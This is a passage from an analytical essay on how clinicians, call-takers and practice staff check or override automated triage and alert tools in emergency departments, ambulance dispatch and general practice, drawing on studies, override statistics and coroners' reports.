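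The result also does not show that agreeing with the tool makes nurses better. Taylor and colleagues raise the possibility that the high-agreement nurses had more clinical skill and so knew when to follow the tool. The press article describes their advantage mainly as higher sensitivity to serious illness. A nurse can increase her sensitivity by raising patients' priority and never lowering it, but this also increases over-triage, so higher sensitivity alone can't establish better judgement.

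A department could check whether nurses are assessing patients themselves or just accepting the model's recommendation by asking them to record a triage level before the recommendation appears, at least for a random sample of patients. It would then know how often the nurse and the model agree independently, and how often a nurse changes a correct first judgement to match the model. The second figure matters because a nurse's agreement rate could rise from 92% to 100% over two years while her wrong labels doubled from 50 to 100, and a manager who counted agreement as successful adoption would mistake this for an improvement.

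A study at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York suggests that a nurse's opinion may sometimes add little to a model's prediction. *AI can boost triage efficiency in emergency departments, Mount Sinai finds*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reports that researchers compared a model's forecasts of hospital admission with those of more than 500 nurses, over nearly 50,000 visits to seven hospitals. Combining the two sets of forecasts did not significantly improve accuracy. But predicting admission is a narrower task than deciding who can safely wait, and average accuracy over 50,000 visits would barely change if nurses caught serious errors by the model in a few dozen patients.

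### No month-by-month record of overrides

No published study appears to track triage nurses' override rates month by month after the introduction of TriageGO, its American competitor KATE, eCTAS (the electronic version of the Canadian triage scale) or the tools in a group of recent Shanghai pilots. Taylor and colleagues pooled 180 days into one period, which hides any change in the override rate during that time. The literature therefore doesn't show whether checking of recommended levels declines, holds steady or was limited from the first day.

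Reports on KATE give only partial evidence of how checking changes over time. The tool reads the intake form, the nurse's notes and any existing hospital record, and suggests a level on the Emergency Severity Index. Its validation study, *Improving Emergency Department ESI Acuity Assignment Using Machine Learning* (2020), had no information about the nurses whose triage it used. Both sites offered formal triage training, but not every nurse had taken it. An untrained nurse has less knowledge to check a recommendation against, so a service tracking overrides over time would have to record who was trained and when.

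UMass Memorial Health in Massachusetts began a pilot of KATE in February 2023 and later extended it to its other emergency departments. TechTarget's *Using AI to support nurses managing ED triage* reports that experienced nurses worried about the tool's mistakes and their own liability. Managers worked with the union to assure nurses that they would have the final say and would not get into trouble for overriding the tool. Ken Shanahan, a senior nursing director, said about 55% of triage levels were accurate at the start and 65% to 70% later. His figures come from an interview, and other improvement projects were running at the same time. If they are roughly right, about a third of the final levels were still wrong.

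Shanahan also recalled that, within the first few weeks, a nurse disagreed with the tool about how ill a patient was. About 20 minutes later the patient had a seizure, and the nurse concluded that the software had picked up something she had missed. The staff were "definitely sold at that point", he said. One case is very little evidence about a tool's error rate, and nurses don't hear about all cases equally. If a nurse rejects a recommendation to move a patient up and the patient collapses, the whole department hears about it, but if the patient sits safely for three hours, nobody mentions it. Nurses who learn from memorable cases will tend to trust the tool more than its record justifies.

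Jiang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Psychological safety and perceived risk are associated with emergency nurses' intention*, surveyed triage nurses at the nine Shanghai hospitals between June and August 2025. The software there takes vital signs from the hospital's information system, analyses the text of the patient's complaint and recommends one of four triage levels, which the nurse can accept, question or override. Of 196 eligible nurses, 162 returned usable questionnaires. Those who felt able to question or override the software without blame had a more favourable attitude to it, and those with a more favourable attitude were more willing to keep using it. Each nurse answered only once, after at least three months of use, so the survey can't show change over time. It also measured willingness to use the software, which doesn't show how often nurses check its recommendations.

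The Shanghai pilots would suit a follow-up study because, as Jiang and colleagues note, the software did not revise its own rules during the survey period. If the rules stay fixed, a falling override rate can't be the result of a better model. Suitable data may already exist in Taiwan. *Validation of a five-level triage system in pediatric trauma* covers injured children at six emergency departments from 2015 to 2019, where a computerised scale assigned a level that trained nurses could change. Five years of such records would be enough to plot each nurse's changes to the assigned levels by quarter.

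Most research has focused on the models themselves. A review of their effects in practice, *Clinical Impact of Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage Systems in Emergency Departments*, included only six studies from 2020 to 2025, with samples ranging from 146 to 22,272 patients. Ashour and El-Banna (2026) reviewed 27 studies of triage technology. In the four that dealt with critical illness in adults, the pooled area under the curve was 0.874, meaning the model ranked a randomly chosen patient who became critically ill above a randomly chosen one who did not about 87% of the time. They conclude that such figures do not establish readiness for clinical use. The figures also don't measure how nurses use a model's output after years of seeing it.

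### Whether responses to alerts decline

Alerts are easier to study over time because each one has a date and a recorded response. *Evaluating alert fatigue over time to EHR-based clinical trial alerts* (Embi and Leonard, 2012) reported the 36-week fall in responses to trial-recruitment alerts mentioned earlier. The alerts appeared on a doctor's screen during an appointment if the patient might be suitable for a research study.

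Sources differ on how fast that fall was. Fierce Healthcare's *EHR alerts help recruit patients for clinical trials* gives the decline as 2.7% every two weeks, with 30% to 40% still responding at the end, while Ancker and colleagues cite it as approximately 2.7% per week. The two-week figure fits the other numbers. If a response rate started at 50% and fell by 2.7% of its current value every two weeks, it would be about 31% after 36 weeks. If it fell by that proportion every week, it would be about 19%, well below what either source reports.

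Health Data Management's *Study* found that doctors' referrals of patients to the study fell faster than their responses to the alerts. Doctors may have been answering just to clear the screen, or they may have already referred the most suitable patients, so that "no" was more often the right answer. Either way, a hospital that counted only responses would have underestimated how quickly the alerts were becoming less useful.

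A study like this can't separate the effects of time since launch and the number of alerts received, because the two rise together. Ancker and colleagues tried to separate them, and found effects of clutter and repetition that are visible in the raw acceptance rates. Clinicians who received relatively few reminders per visit accepted 26.7% of them, compared with 15.8% for those who received more. Clinicians who received few repeats accepted 25.4%, compared with 17.0% for those who received many. These comparisons are between clinicians, who may also differ in their patients and habits.

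Acceptance of the six new reminders showed no general decline after launch, but individual trends varied. Acceptance of a flu vaccination reminder for patients over 65 peaked early and then dropped. The researchers think this was most likely because patients seen late in the season had already had the vaccine elsewhere. Acceptance of two others rose slowly for six months and then slowly fell, and the remaining three showed no clear pattern.

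The two studies can both be right. Embi and Leonard used alerts to ask doctors to do extra work for a research project, which is easy to put off. The New York clinicians typically received more than 4,000 reminders a year, so a new reminder was one of many. If they had learned to skim reminders in general before the data begin, their response rate to a new one would start low and could not fall much further.

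The same records show how much an override count can exaggerate the number of separate decisions clinicians make. When a clinician had dismissed a reminder for a patient, later instances of the same reminder for that patient that year were dismissed 87.9% of the time, compared with 51.9% when the clinician had accepted the first one. For drug alerts, the figures were 99.9% and 58.4%. A doctor who has decided, with good reason, that a patient can take a drug despite a warning will dismiss the warning at every renewal, and the system will log that one decision as perhaps ten overrides.

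Measuring responses per alert instead of per patient can create the appearance of fatigue. *A Closer Look at the “Right” Format for Clinical Decision Support* compared the 19 weeks before and after the redesign of one advisory. The average number of times it fired rose from 1.12 to 4.92 per patient, but staff clicked its link 0.67 times per patient in both periods. Clicks per firing therefore fell from about 0.60 to 0.14.

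Researchers have no agreed way to settle such cases. Ray, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Alert fatigue measurement in clinical decision support*, examined 22 systematic reviews and found only one that defined alert fatigue operationally, using the number of alerts as a proxy. They recommend looking for a significant and sustained fall in appropriate responses from an established baseline. By that standard, responses to the advisory above show no sign of fatigue. Embi and Leonard's study found a sustained fall in responses but did not establish how many of the missing responses would have been appropriate.

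Ray and colleagues add a useful test for alert fatigue. A fatigued clinician no longer reads alerts, so she should dismiss every type at similar rates. If she dismisses one type far more often than another, she is still telling them apart, even if she misjudges some. But their definition requires a fall from a higher baseline, so a hospital where staff ignored an alert from the first week would not count as having alert fatigue.

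*Comparison of methods of alert acknowledgement by critical care clinicians* describes a study in an intensive care unit that was meant to compare acknowledging sepsis alerts through the patient record with doing so by text paging. Too few clinicians acknowledged the alerts for the researchers to test their hypothesis. Residents showed little interest in the software that carried the alerts, and clinicians complained of interruption and information overload.

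### Recent studies of sepsis and deterioration alerts

Recent studies of alerts for sepsis and for patients whose condition is getting worse report plenty of dissatisfaction but little about change over time. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees*, published in January 2026, found that many trainee doctors regarded existing sepsis alerts as disruptive and unhelpful. It notes that designers of such alerts tend to deliberately favour catching every case over avoiding false alarms. *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* drew on single interviews with 20 junior Australian doctors, three of whom had been at their hospital for less than two months. Single interviews can explain why doctors dismiss alerts now, but they can't establish whether those doctors used to read them.

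*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, covers 48 studies that examined alerting. Thirty reported mainly negative effects, 14 positive and four mixed. In several studies, staff ignored alarms, including some that might have signalled real deterioration. In some, staff switched alarms off or avoided using them because earlier experience had exhausted the nurses. Once an alarm is switched off, it produces no more alerts to override, so a count of overrides would not show that staff had stopped using it.

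*Generating evidence using electronic alerts during routine care* describes a recruitment trial that showed 216 clinicians 1,191 alerts in 2023, inviting them to enrol patients with acute heart failure. They enrolled 23 patients, 16% of those eligible. On days when clinicians saw one of these alerts, they also saw a median of 28 unrelated ones. Most of the repeat alerts were for patients who never enrolled. Patients who did enrol had typically triggered only two alerts beforehand, while the median across all patients was 12 before the researchers changed the protocol and six afterwards.

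An alert designed to miss nobody can lead nurses to fewer patients than a stricter one if its extra false alarms make them respond less reliably. Suppose 20 of 1,000 patients have sepsis. An alert that catches 90% of them and also fires for 15% of the other patients produces 18 true alarms and 147 false ones, so about one alarm in nine is right. A stricter alert that catches 70% and fires for 5% of the others produces 14 true alarms and 49 false ones, so about two in nine are right. If nurses follow up half of the first alert's true alarms and four-fifths of the second's, they reach nine patients with sepsis using the first alert and about 11 using the second. These follow-up rates are invented for illustration.

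### Acceptance and dismissal

In their discussion, Ancker and colleagues mention probability matching, the tendency to respond to a signal about as often as it is correct. A nurse who did this with the first sepsis alert, and chose which alarms to follow up without reading them, would respond to about 11% of them and reach only about two of the 18 patients with sepsis.

When most alerts are false, it is easy to dismiss the correct ones too. A tool that recommends a level for every patient has the opposite problem. Most of its recommendations are sound, so nurses can easily fall into accepting them and let a wrong level stand, much as radiologists adopted wrong mammogram ratings in the laboratory.

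Nurses can have the same reason for not checking a recommended level as for not checking an alert. Suppose the recommendation is wrong 2% of the time and the alert is right 2% of the time. In both cases, a careful look changes what the nurse does for two patients in a hundred and takes time without changing anything for the other 98. If the stakes are equal, the earlier rule for when a check is worthwhile gives the same answer for both. But greater accuracy gives the nurse more reason to check an alert and less reason to check a recommendation.

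Hospitals therefore have to interpret the two override rates differently. Fewer overrides of recommended levels, or more overrides of alerts, could mean that staff have stopped checking. KATE gives both a recommended level and an early warning for sepsis, so a nurse could drift towards accepting the levels and dismissing the warnings on the same screen. These two changes could cancel out in a combined override rate.

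Nurses may also respond differently to upward and downward recommendations. If a tool often suggests moving up patients who turn out to be well, nurses may start treating these suggestions as false alarms. They may still accept suggestions to move patients down, because these free a bed and rarely lead to visible trouble. Both responses would increase under-triage. A department could detect this, even if the overall override rate stayed flat, by recording upward and downward recommendations separately with the nurse's response to each.

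## Emergency call handling and ambulance dispatch

Emergency call-takers have only a voice to go on, often a frightened relative's, whereas a triage nurse can see the patient. In Britain, call-takers usually have no clinical training. Ambulance services therefore give them a script, and software turns the answers into a priority label. The call-taker may object to the label, a clinician may ring the patient back before an ambulance sets off, and an auditor may listen to the recording later. Dispatch research also includes a measure of how staff responded to a machine's advice over almost four years, and no similar measure seems to exist for hospital triage tools.

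### From a call to a category

Some call-takers on both sides of the Atlantic use a script called the Medical Priority Dispatch System (MPDS). The call-taker uses the caller's first answers to choose a complaint, such as breathing problems, and reads out the questions for it. The software then returns a code. According to Azizi Search's *Advanced Medical Priority Dispatch System*, the code has a number from 1 to 36 for the complaint, a letter for how serious it may be, and a final number for further detail. A suspected cardiac arrest in a patient who isn't breathing is 9-E-1, and a superficial animal bite is 3-A-3.

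Each service decides which response goes with which code. England groups responses into four categories, with target times of 7 minutes for Category 1, 18 minutes for Category 2, 2 hours for Category 3 and 3 hours for Category 4.

Some English services use a different script, NHS Pathways. *Daniel Forrest* (Andrews, 2026), a coroner's report, describes one call handled with it. Mr Forrest, 85, fell outside his home at about 17:12 and hit his head on the kerb. A bystander called South East Coast Ambulance Service, and Pathways put the call in Category 3. The call-taker read out the closing script, which says an ambulance is being arranged, and added that it would take 3 hours and 47 minutes.

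In fact nobody was arranging an ambulance yet. At this service a clinician checks, or "validates", the category of each Category 3 call before it joins the dispatch queue. Clinicians first rang back at 20:42, three and a half hours after the call, and tried again at 21:02, but they had only the bystander's number. At 21:05 the call joined the queue without validation. When the family rang at 21:48, the call-taker did not go through the questions again. The family cancelled the ambulance at 23:45. Mr Forrest fell again during the night and died of a head injury the next day. The coroner found too little evidence to say that the first delay contributed to his death.

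Staff tried to review this call, as the procedure required, but they started late and failed because a phone number was missing. Category 3 became the default label.

MPDS allows call-takers to override a recommended code upwards, and ambulance services write their own rules about when call-takers may do so. The version history of *Control Services*, the London Ambulance Service's call-taking procedures, lists a July 2016 amendment that clarified which overrides to use. Anyone plotting the service's override rate would need to know that date, because a rule change can move the rate even if call-takers are just as alert as before.

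A call's category can also drop when new information arrives. Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Joseph Miller Prevention of future deaths report* (2024) describes a call about a man having a seizure, which began as Category 1 and dropped to Category 3 when the caller reported that the fit had stopped. He had another seizure, became unconscious and later died. The coroner was concerned that East Midlands Ambulance Service had lowered the call in line with its own pathway, whereas the neighbouring North West service would have kept it at Category 1. An audit against the East Midlands rules would have found nothing wrong with the call.

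### When a departure from the script is a check

Services train call-takers to ask the questions exactly as written. A call-taker who departs from the wording may be catching a wrong label or causing one, and the two cases look the same in a log of departures.

Kirby, Voss and Benger (2023), in *Identifying patients at imminent risk of out-of-hospital cardiac arrest*, interviewed 12 control-room staff at two English services that use MPDS. Participants said that inexperienced call-takers stick closely to the script, while experienced ones depart from it when they think this is better for the patient. One participant wanted to ask a follow-up question about a conscious patient, but the script didn't allow it. This call-taker instead used an instruction that MPDS provides for unconscious patients, telling the caller to look carefully and describe what they see and hear.

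Call-takers who depart from the script may be exercising skill, or they may be in an early stage of procedural drift. Interviews can't show which, because the call-takers are judging for themselves whether the departure helped. They also rarely find out whether it did, since services do not routinely tell them what happened to their patients.

Kirby and colleagues contrasted these opinions with a 2007 study by Clawson and others of a year of London calls. The study compared how often paramedics took the patient to hospital as an emergency when dispatchers had moved the call up one level and when they had left it at the recommended level. If dispatchers could sense danger that the script missed, the calls they moved up should have led to emergency journeys more often. They did not (odds ratio 0.89), and the researchers concluded that the protocol was more accurate than dispatchers' instincts.

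That conclusion is too strong for the data. The 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 2.33, so the true odds of an emergency journey after an override could have been anywhere from about a third to more than twice the odds without one. For cardiac arrest the interval ran from 0 to 41, which is so wide that we can conclude almost nothing from it. The study neither supports nor refutes the belief that dispatchers' overrides pick out sicker patients.

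The accuracy of the scripts is uncertain too. *A comparison of two emergency medical dispatch protocols with respect to accuracy* describes a Swedish simulation in which 53 call-takers handled calls from actors playing set scenarios. They gave the right priority in 54% of calls under one protocol and 48% under the other. Most errors under the first were over-triage, but under the second nearly a quarter of all calls received too low a priority. *The accuracy of medical dispatch*, a systematic review, rates the evidence for dispatch systems in general as low or very low. Labels this unreliable give a reviewer many errors to catch, but a call-taker with a few weeks' training may not be able to recognise them.

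Departures from protocol are common in calls that went badly. *Preventable deaths following emergency medical dispatch*, a Danish audit drawing on almost 200,000 calls, found that 13 of 18 potentially preventable deaths involved a failure to follow the protocol. The audit cites Norwegian research in which call-takers followed a similar protocol in 75% of calls. If Danish practice was comparable, departures were nearly three times as common among the deaths as among calls in general. But auditors who know that a patient died may look harder for a broken rule. Some of these departures were also probably questions skipped in haste, which are very different from an experienced call-taker's decision to ask an extra question.

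### Compliance with the script, and what happens to it over time

*Effect of a Comprehensive Quality Management Process on Compliance With Protocol* (Clawson, Cady and colleagues, 1998) is the best-known evidence that audit changes call-takers' behaviour. Dispatchers at one centre worked for two months without feedback on their performance and then for two months with it. Average compliance with MPDS rose from 76.4% to 96.2%, and the standard deviation of scores fell from 10.2 points to 4.0.

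A rise of 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance, but the study had no comparison group. Every member of the team also worked for Medical Priority Consultants or for the National Academy of Emergency Medical Dispatch, which sets the system's accreditation standards. Most importantly for the long run, nobody withdrew the feedback to see whether compliance fell back to 76%, and two months is too short to show whether it would have slipped with the feedback still in place. Good data on lapsed audits are hard to find. Still, the 76.4% compliance before feedback shows that a centre can have a detailed script and depart from it in many calls when nobody reports back to staff.

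Experienced staff might comply more because they have had more practice, or less because they have grown confident. The interviews suggest that they comply less, but the interviews took place over one summer and didn't follow anyone from novice to veteran. Participants also described heavy staff turnover, which could hide a decline in compliance among the people who stay.

Audits cover only a small sample of calls. San Mateo County in California requires a monthly review of 3% of emergency medical calls or 100 calls, whichever is greater. Suppose a centre has 30 call-takers and audits 100 calls a month, about three each. If a call-taker puts 2% of calls in the wrong category, one of those calls would be audited roughly once every 15 months. Three calls a month are enough to notice someone who reads out questions carelessly on every call, but they reveal little about rare mistakes in judging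 urgency.

Auditors also usually lack the information needed to judge urgency. *Telephone CPR Instructions in Emergency Dispatch Systems* surveyed American 911 centres and found that 46% reviewed at least a tenth of their recorded calls, but only 7% looked at the ambulance crews' records. Without those records, reviewers could tell whether a call-taker had followed the script, but had no routine way of learning from the crew whether the patient was as ill as the label implied.

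*Derek Burt* (Taylor, 2026) describes a recent inquest involving a call about an 81-year-old man who was bleeding heavily from his foot. A telecare operator relayed the call from his wife, who could not leave her bed. South East Coast put it in Category 2, and a clinician then reviewed it using the call-taker's notes, which omitted that he had already been bleeding for 20 minutes, that he was groaning and not responding normally, and that his wife could not help him. He died before he could receive treatment. An audit had scored the call as 95% compliant, which led the coroner to question the quality of the auditing system.

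The clinician could have been very careful and still have missed those three facts. In the formulas given at the start, opening the case raises the checking rate, but the detection rate depends on what the case contains when the reviewer opens it. Staff had also made about 15 calls to phones that Mrs Burt could not reach, though the telecare company could have connected them to the speaker in her bedroom. The service is now taking part in Tortoise, a pilot that uses AI to make notes more accurate. This might have supplied the missing facts, but it would also give the call-taker another automated output to check during the call.

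Compliance audits can discourage checking as well as fail to measure it. At the services Kirby and colleagues studied, audit scores affected whether call-takers could work overtime or win promotion. One participant said experienced colleagues deviate anyway, while newer ones are afraid to because they know they will fail the audit. Another said a call-taker had to be brave to move a call up to Category 1 late on, because the service might then miss the shorter target time and the dispatcher might blame the call-taker. At such a service, a fall in upward overrides might only mean that call-takers had stopped objecting to labels they thought were wrong.

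### Cardiac arrest alerts in Copenhagen

Machine-learning tools can assess emergency calls alongside the call-taker. In Copenhagen, where the dispatchers are nurses and paramedics, one such model analysed calls as they happened and estimated every second the chance that the patient was in cardiac arrest. When the estimate passed a threshold, the system could show an alert on the dispatcher's screen. Blomberg, Christensen and colleagues (2021), in *Effect of Machine Learning on Dispatcher Recognition of Out-of-Hospital Cardiac Arrest*, tested the model from September 2018 to December 2019. Each time the estimate passed the threshold, the system randomly either showed the dispatcher the alert or suppressed it.

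Dispatchers who saw the model's alert recognised 296 of 318 confirmed cardiac arrests (93.1%), while those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). The difference was not statistically significant (P = 0.15). Both groups took about 1.7 minutes on average to recognise an arrest. The model had identified all of these arrests, so dispatchers who acted on every alert would have recognised all 318.

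Blomberg and colleagues conclude that dispatchers did not comply with the alerts, and say in hindsight that they should have taught the dispatchers more about the tool. They also want a model with fewer false alarms, since 82% of the alerts in the intervention group were false. Because the same dispatchers handled calls with and without alerts, they may have learned from the alerts and done better on the other calls, which would have reduced the difference between the two groups.

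The alert also had little room to improve recognition. The researchers had planned for a difference of 10 percentage points, but dispatchers without the alert already recognised 90.5% of these arrests, so the gain could have been at most 9.5 points even if dispatchers had followed every alert.

It seems likely that dispatchers ignored the alerts because four out of five were wrong, particularly when they were already talking to someone at the patient's side. The number of alerts is an unlikely reason. The intervention group generated 2,581 over 16 months, or about five a day for the whole control room, while the New York clinicians in the study by Ancker and colleagues each received thousands of reminders a year.

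Whether they were right to do so depends on the consequences of a false alarm. If dispatchers had acted on every alert across all the calls the model processed, they would have recognised 54 more arrests and sent 1,519 more ambulances on a full cardiac arrest response, or about 28 extra responses for each additional arrest. An ambulance service might well accept that ratio, since someone whose heart has stopped needs help within minutes, but a dispatcher deciding about a single call sees only an alert that is probably false.

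The published results are totals for the whole period, so they don't show whether attention to the alerts declined. The system did record the exact time of each alert and whether the dispatcher heeded it, which are the data needed to plot attention month by month. Dispatchers may have ignored the alerts from the first week, as the remark about education would suggest, or they may have learned to ignore them over time.

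### Almost four years of risk scores in Sweden

A Swedish trial reports a trend. *Machine learning assisted differentiation of low acuity patients at dispatch* (Spangler, Morelli and colleagues, 2026) studied moments when one ambulance was free and two or more low-priority patients were waiting for it. Recruitment began at a control centre in Uppsala in February 2021 and at another in Västmanland in June 2024, and ended in December 2024. The ambulance dispatcher selected the waiting patients on screen and pressed a button. In half the cases, chosen at random, the screen then marked the patient with the highest risk score. In both groups, the dispatcher talked to the nurses who had taken the calls, then decided which patient would get the ambulance.

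The researchers judged each decision by the patients' National Early Warning Scores, which they calculated from the first vital signs staff recorded when they reached each patient. A decision counted as correct if the first ambulance went to the patient with the highest score, or to one of those tied for it.

| How the ambulance was assigned | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| At random | 55.7% |
| By dispatchers without the risk score | 62.5% |
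| By dispatchers with the risk score | 68.3% |
| By always following the risk score (estimate) | 72.2% |

The gain from 62.5% to 68.3% is only just significant (P = 0.047). Spangler and colleagues warn that changing only the random numbers they used to fill in missing vital signs can move the P value above or below the significance threshold.

Dispatchers who saw the risk score sent the ambulance to the marked patient in 80.9% of cases, compared with the 54.0% in which they would have chosen that patient without the mark. They overruled the tool in about 126 of 660 cases and, by the estimate in the last row, made about 26 fewer correct decisions than if they had always followed it. Vital signs don't capture everything a nurse hears on the phone, so some of those 126 decisions may have been better than they look. Still, the triage nurses who often disagreed with their tool also did worse than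 it would have done alone.

The color of each mark also showed dispatchers where checking was most useful, but they apparently did not use this information. The mark was red when the model was confident and orange when it was not. Following a red mark would have been correct 78.5% of the time, and following an orange one 67.4%. A dispatcher with limited time should therefore have focused on checking the orange marks, but compliance was nearly the same for both, at 81.7% for red and 80.3% for orange.

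Spangler and colleagues also tested whether compliance with the score changed over time. They thought it might rise as using the tool became routine, or fall as dispatchers lost trust in it. They found no evidence of a change, with an odds ratio for following the score of 0.98 per month (95% confidence interval 0.97 to 1.001, P = 0.07).

The estimated monthly change is small, but it compounds. Over the 46 months of recruitment, a monthly factor of 0.98 would multiply the odds of following the score by about 0.39. If compliance averaged 80.9% and the estimate is right, compliance would have fallen from about 87% at the beginning to about 73% at the end. The data are compatible with a large fall or no change at all, but not with much of a rise. Even at the top of the interval, the odds would have grown by only about 5% in four years.

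On this evidence, dispatchers did not follow the score more often over time, as we would expect if they were growing complacent. They may have become more willing to overrule it, which wouldn't necessarily be an improvement, given the drawbacks of overruling it.

However, the trial may not resemble ordinary use. Dispatchers saw a risk score only about 21 times a month, across one or two whole control centres. In the other half of the cases they had to decide without it, which kept them in practice, and the protocol required them to talk to the nurses each time. Without these conditions, dispatchers might more easily form a habit of accepting the mark. The median time from pressing the button to sending an ambulance was 202 seconds without the score and 96 seconds with it, which may be a sign of this. Dispatchers may have saved that time because they used the mark to settle hard choices quickly,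 or because they had shorter conversations with the nurses.

Dispatchers evidently liked having the score. The group with the score was larger than expected by chance, and Spangler and colleagues suspect that some dispatchers repeated the comparison when the screen didn't show one.

Little other research has examined how such tools are used in practice. *Artificial Intelligence in Emergency Medical Call-Taking and Dispatch Operations*, a scoping review, found five studies of AI support for dispatch decisions, only one of which was a prospective randomised trial. Three developed and tested models on past data, so they cannot show how dispatchers respond to the scores.

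### Calls that wait for a clinician

A service can count how often clinicians review waiting calls within the time its policy sets, which it cannot do for the checks described so far. In England and Wales, coroners report publicly when an inquest reveals a risk of further deaths, and several of these reports concern calls that clinicians reviewed late or not at all.

*Philip Ross* (Ridge, 2024) gives the fullest account. Mr Ross fell at home and could not move, and his wife called South East Coast at 23:25. The service put the call in Category 3. Its written aim, following an NHS England protocol, was to validate Category 3 and 4 calls within 90 minutes. Mrs Ross rang again several times, growing more anxious. At 00:48 her husband was worse, and the service accepted at the inquest that the call-taker should have repeated the triage questions. Nobody did so until 01:42, about two hours and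 20 minutes after the first call, when a nurse raised the call to Category 2. An ambulance arrived at around 02:30, and he died in hospital 15 days later. The court heard that the delay occurred because the service had too few clinicians for the surge in calls that night.

A rough calculation shows how quickly this can happen without anyone becoming less careful. Suppose 10 calls an hour normally need validation and the clinicians on duty can handle 12. On a busy night, 18 arrive each hour and the clinicians still handle 12, so the backlog grows by six an hour. After three hours, 18 calls are waiting and a new one will wait 90 minutes. From then on, every new call misses the target.

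Staff interviewed by Kirby and colleagues described a similar shortage of clinicians. A call-taker worried about a call's category had to find a supervisor and get permission to look for a clinician, and often no clinician was free. One participant put the delay at 15 minutes or more.

The coroners' reports show that review of waiting calls ran late on nights when ambulances were also late. Review tends to fail in a surge, when it is most needed because patients in the lower categories wait longest and have the most time to get worse. The reports don't show that managers put review behind every other task, though this would be plausible, since staff have to answer new calls and can more easily overlook patients already in the queue.

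Review can also lengthen the wait. West Midlands Ambulance Service began sending nearly all Category 3 and 4 calls to a validation team after a pilot in July 2021, aiming to send fewer ambulances. Patient Safety Learning's *New triage policy implicated in 44 year old's death* reports an inquest into the death of a woman with type 1 diabetes who waited 10 hours for this assessment. In Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Andrew Lewis*, clinical confirmation of a Category 3 label took 95 minutes, and the two-hour target began only after that. A measure of how often ambulances met the target would therefore leave out those 95 minutes. The coroner in that case accepted that no ambulance was available to send earlier.

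When nobody reviews a call in time, the patient's safety can depend on whether the call keeps its category. Mr Ross's call stayed in Category 3 until a nurse reached it. Another of the service's policies required a clinician to review certain calls within 40 minutes, and Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Joel Colk Prevention of Future Deaths Report* (2024) describes a call that went up to Category 2 because no clinician had done so. The ambulance arrived 19 minutes later, but the patient was in cardiac arrest and died. Raising an unreviewed call is safer for that patient than leaving it alone, but it wouldn't work for every call. When Mr Forrest's family called after his second fall, 20 Category 2 calls and 110 Category 3 calls were outstanding. Raising all the Category 3 calls would have left 130 patients competing for ambulances meant to arrive in 18 minutes.

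If nobody reviews a call and its label doesn't change, the remaining safeguard is the patient or a relative ringing back, as Mrs Ross did repeatedly. But the coroner in *Miles Robinson* (Courts and Tribunals Judiciary, 2025) points out that people having a heart attack alone may go into cardiac arrest after the call ends and be unable to ring again.

Coroners examine individual deaths, so their reports can't show how often clinicians validate calls on time. At the inquest into Mr Ross's death, South East Coast did not produce evidence that it was meeting its 90-minute aim. His wait could have been an exception, the result of a long decline, or normal for a service that had never had enough clinicians to meet the aim. The times in these reports come from the services' own call records, so the service could find out which by plotting the share of calls validated within 90 minutes, the number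 of calls and the clinician hours on duty for each month since the policy began.

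## Requests for care sorted by software and non-clinical staff

Ambulance call-takers work from a script. People whose problem is not an emergency usually contact their general practice first, where a receptionist may decide how urgent the problem is, using a flowchart, a software suggestion or no aid at all. In some practices a clinician looks at the request before the patient gets an appointment, while in others the receptionist's choice remains the default label until a clinician sees the patient, which may be weeks later.

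### From request to appointment

Patients in England can contact their GP practice by phone, in person or through an online form. During the pandemic, NHS England's *Advice on how to establish a remote ‘total triage’ model* (2020) set out a system in which every patient first gives the practice some information about the problem. Patients sent 2.7 million online requests in October 2023 and 8.3 million in October 2025, according to *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, a literature review by Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026). Spending one minute on each of the October 2025 requests would take clinicians about 138,000 hours.

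The Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates risks to patients in England, looked at these forms in 2024. Its *Digital tools for online consultation in general practice* describes two main designs. Some forms let patients write freely, which is easy, but patients can leave out facts that a doctor needs. Others ask fixed questions, which collect more detail but may focus on one symptom and miss how several are related. Some tools also included AI that advised staff on triage, but some staff understood what it did and how accurate it was better than others. A receptionist who doesn't know how often the advice is wrong can't judge how closely to check it.

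Staff then decide where the request goes, such as to a GP the same day or into a routine slot. Several practices HSSIB visited had capped the number of forms they accepted each day, partly because they worried about the "unknown" risk in unread requests. Since 1 October 2025, practices have had to keep their forms open throughout the working day. Later that month, The Sentinel (2025) reported that patients were using forms meant for non-urgent problems to describe difficulty breathing, rectal bleeding and severe vomiting.

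### Who sorts the requests, and who checks

General practices differ in who sorts requests for care. *Challenges to quality in contemporary, hybrid general practice* found receptionists, back-office staff, pharmacists, nurses and GPs doing it, with different rules and technology.

HSSIB's report describes a patient who went to a practice with a skin problem that they feared was cancer. Staff told them to fill in the online form, and the patient did so, mentioning that they had had skin cancer before. Administrative staff sorted the request the next day and a GP phoned. The GP made a non-urgent referral to dermatology, which was appropriate for the type of cancer suspected.

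While waiting, the patient sent a second form because the problem was getting worse. The symptoms now suggested a more aggressive cancer, but this time the form did not mention the earlier cancer. Administrative staff marked the form as routine because they assumed the patient was already under follow-up. A GP saw the patient two weeks later, suspected the aggressive cancer and referred them urgently. The patient needed complex surgery.

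The patient was waiting for a dermatology appointment, so the assumption was partly reasonable. But whether the new symptoms made that appointment too late was a medical question, and the staff answered it based on the patient being on the waiting list. HSSIB did not investigate the incident. The local investigator said the practice was short of staff and using the tool to manage its workload, and thought that the questions on the form and the way it displayed the patient's history had contributed to the incident.

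*Mark Simpson* (Wilson, 2026), a coroner's report, describes a case in which the label was a decision to take no action. Mr Simpson, 59, was waiting to see a cardiologist when he rang NHS 111, the non-emergency advice line, on 19 September 2025 and reported about seven hours of chest pain. The service advised him to call 999 if the pain became dramatically worse or he felt breathless, and sent his practice a detailed summary. A member of staff without medical qualifications read the summary and decided that no clinician needed to see it, and nobody added it to his record.

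Clinicians at the practice dealt with him twice more. On 29 September he mentioned chest pain at a routine appointment, and a heart tracing was abnormal. On 20 October he told a nurse about another episode, and she asked a GP, who advised him to seek immediate help if the pain came back. He died two days later. His record on those dates did not mention the seven hours of pain, so the unreviewed decision in September made every later review less likely to succeed. The coroner's finding about what might have prevented the death concerned an urgent cardiology appointment. He did not find that a doctor would have saved the patient by reading the summary.

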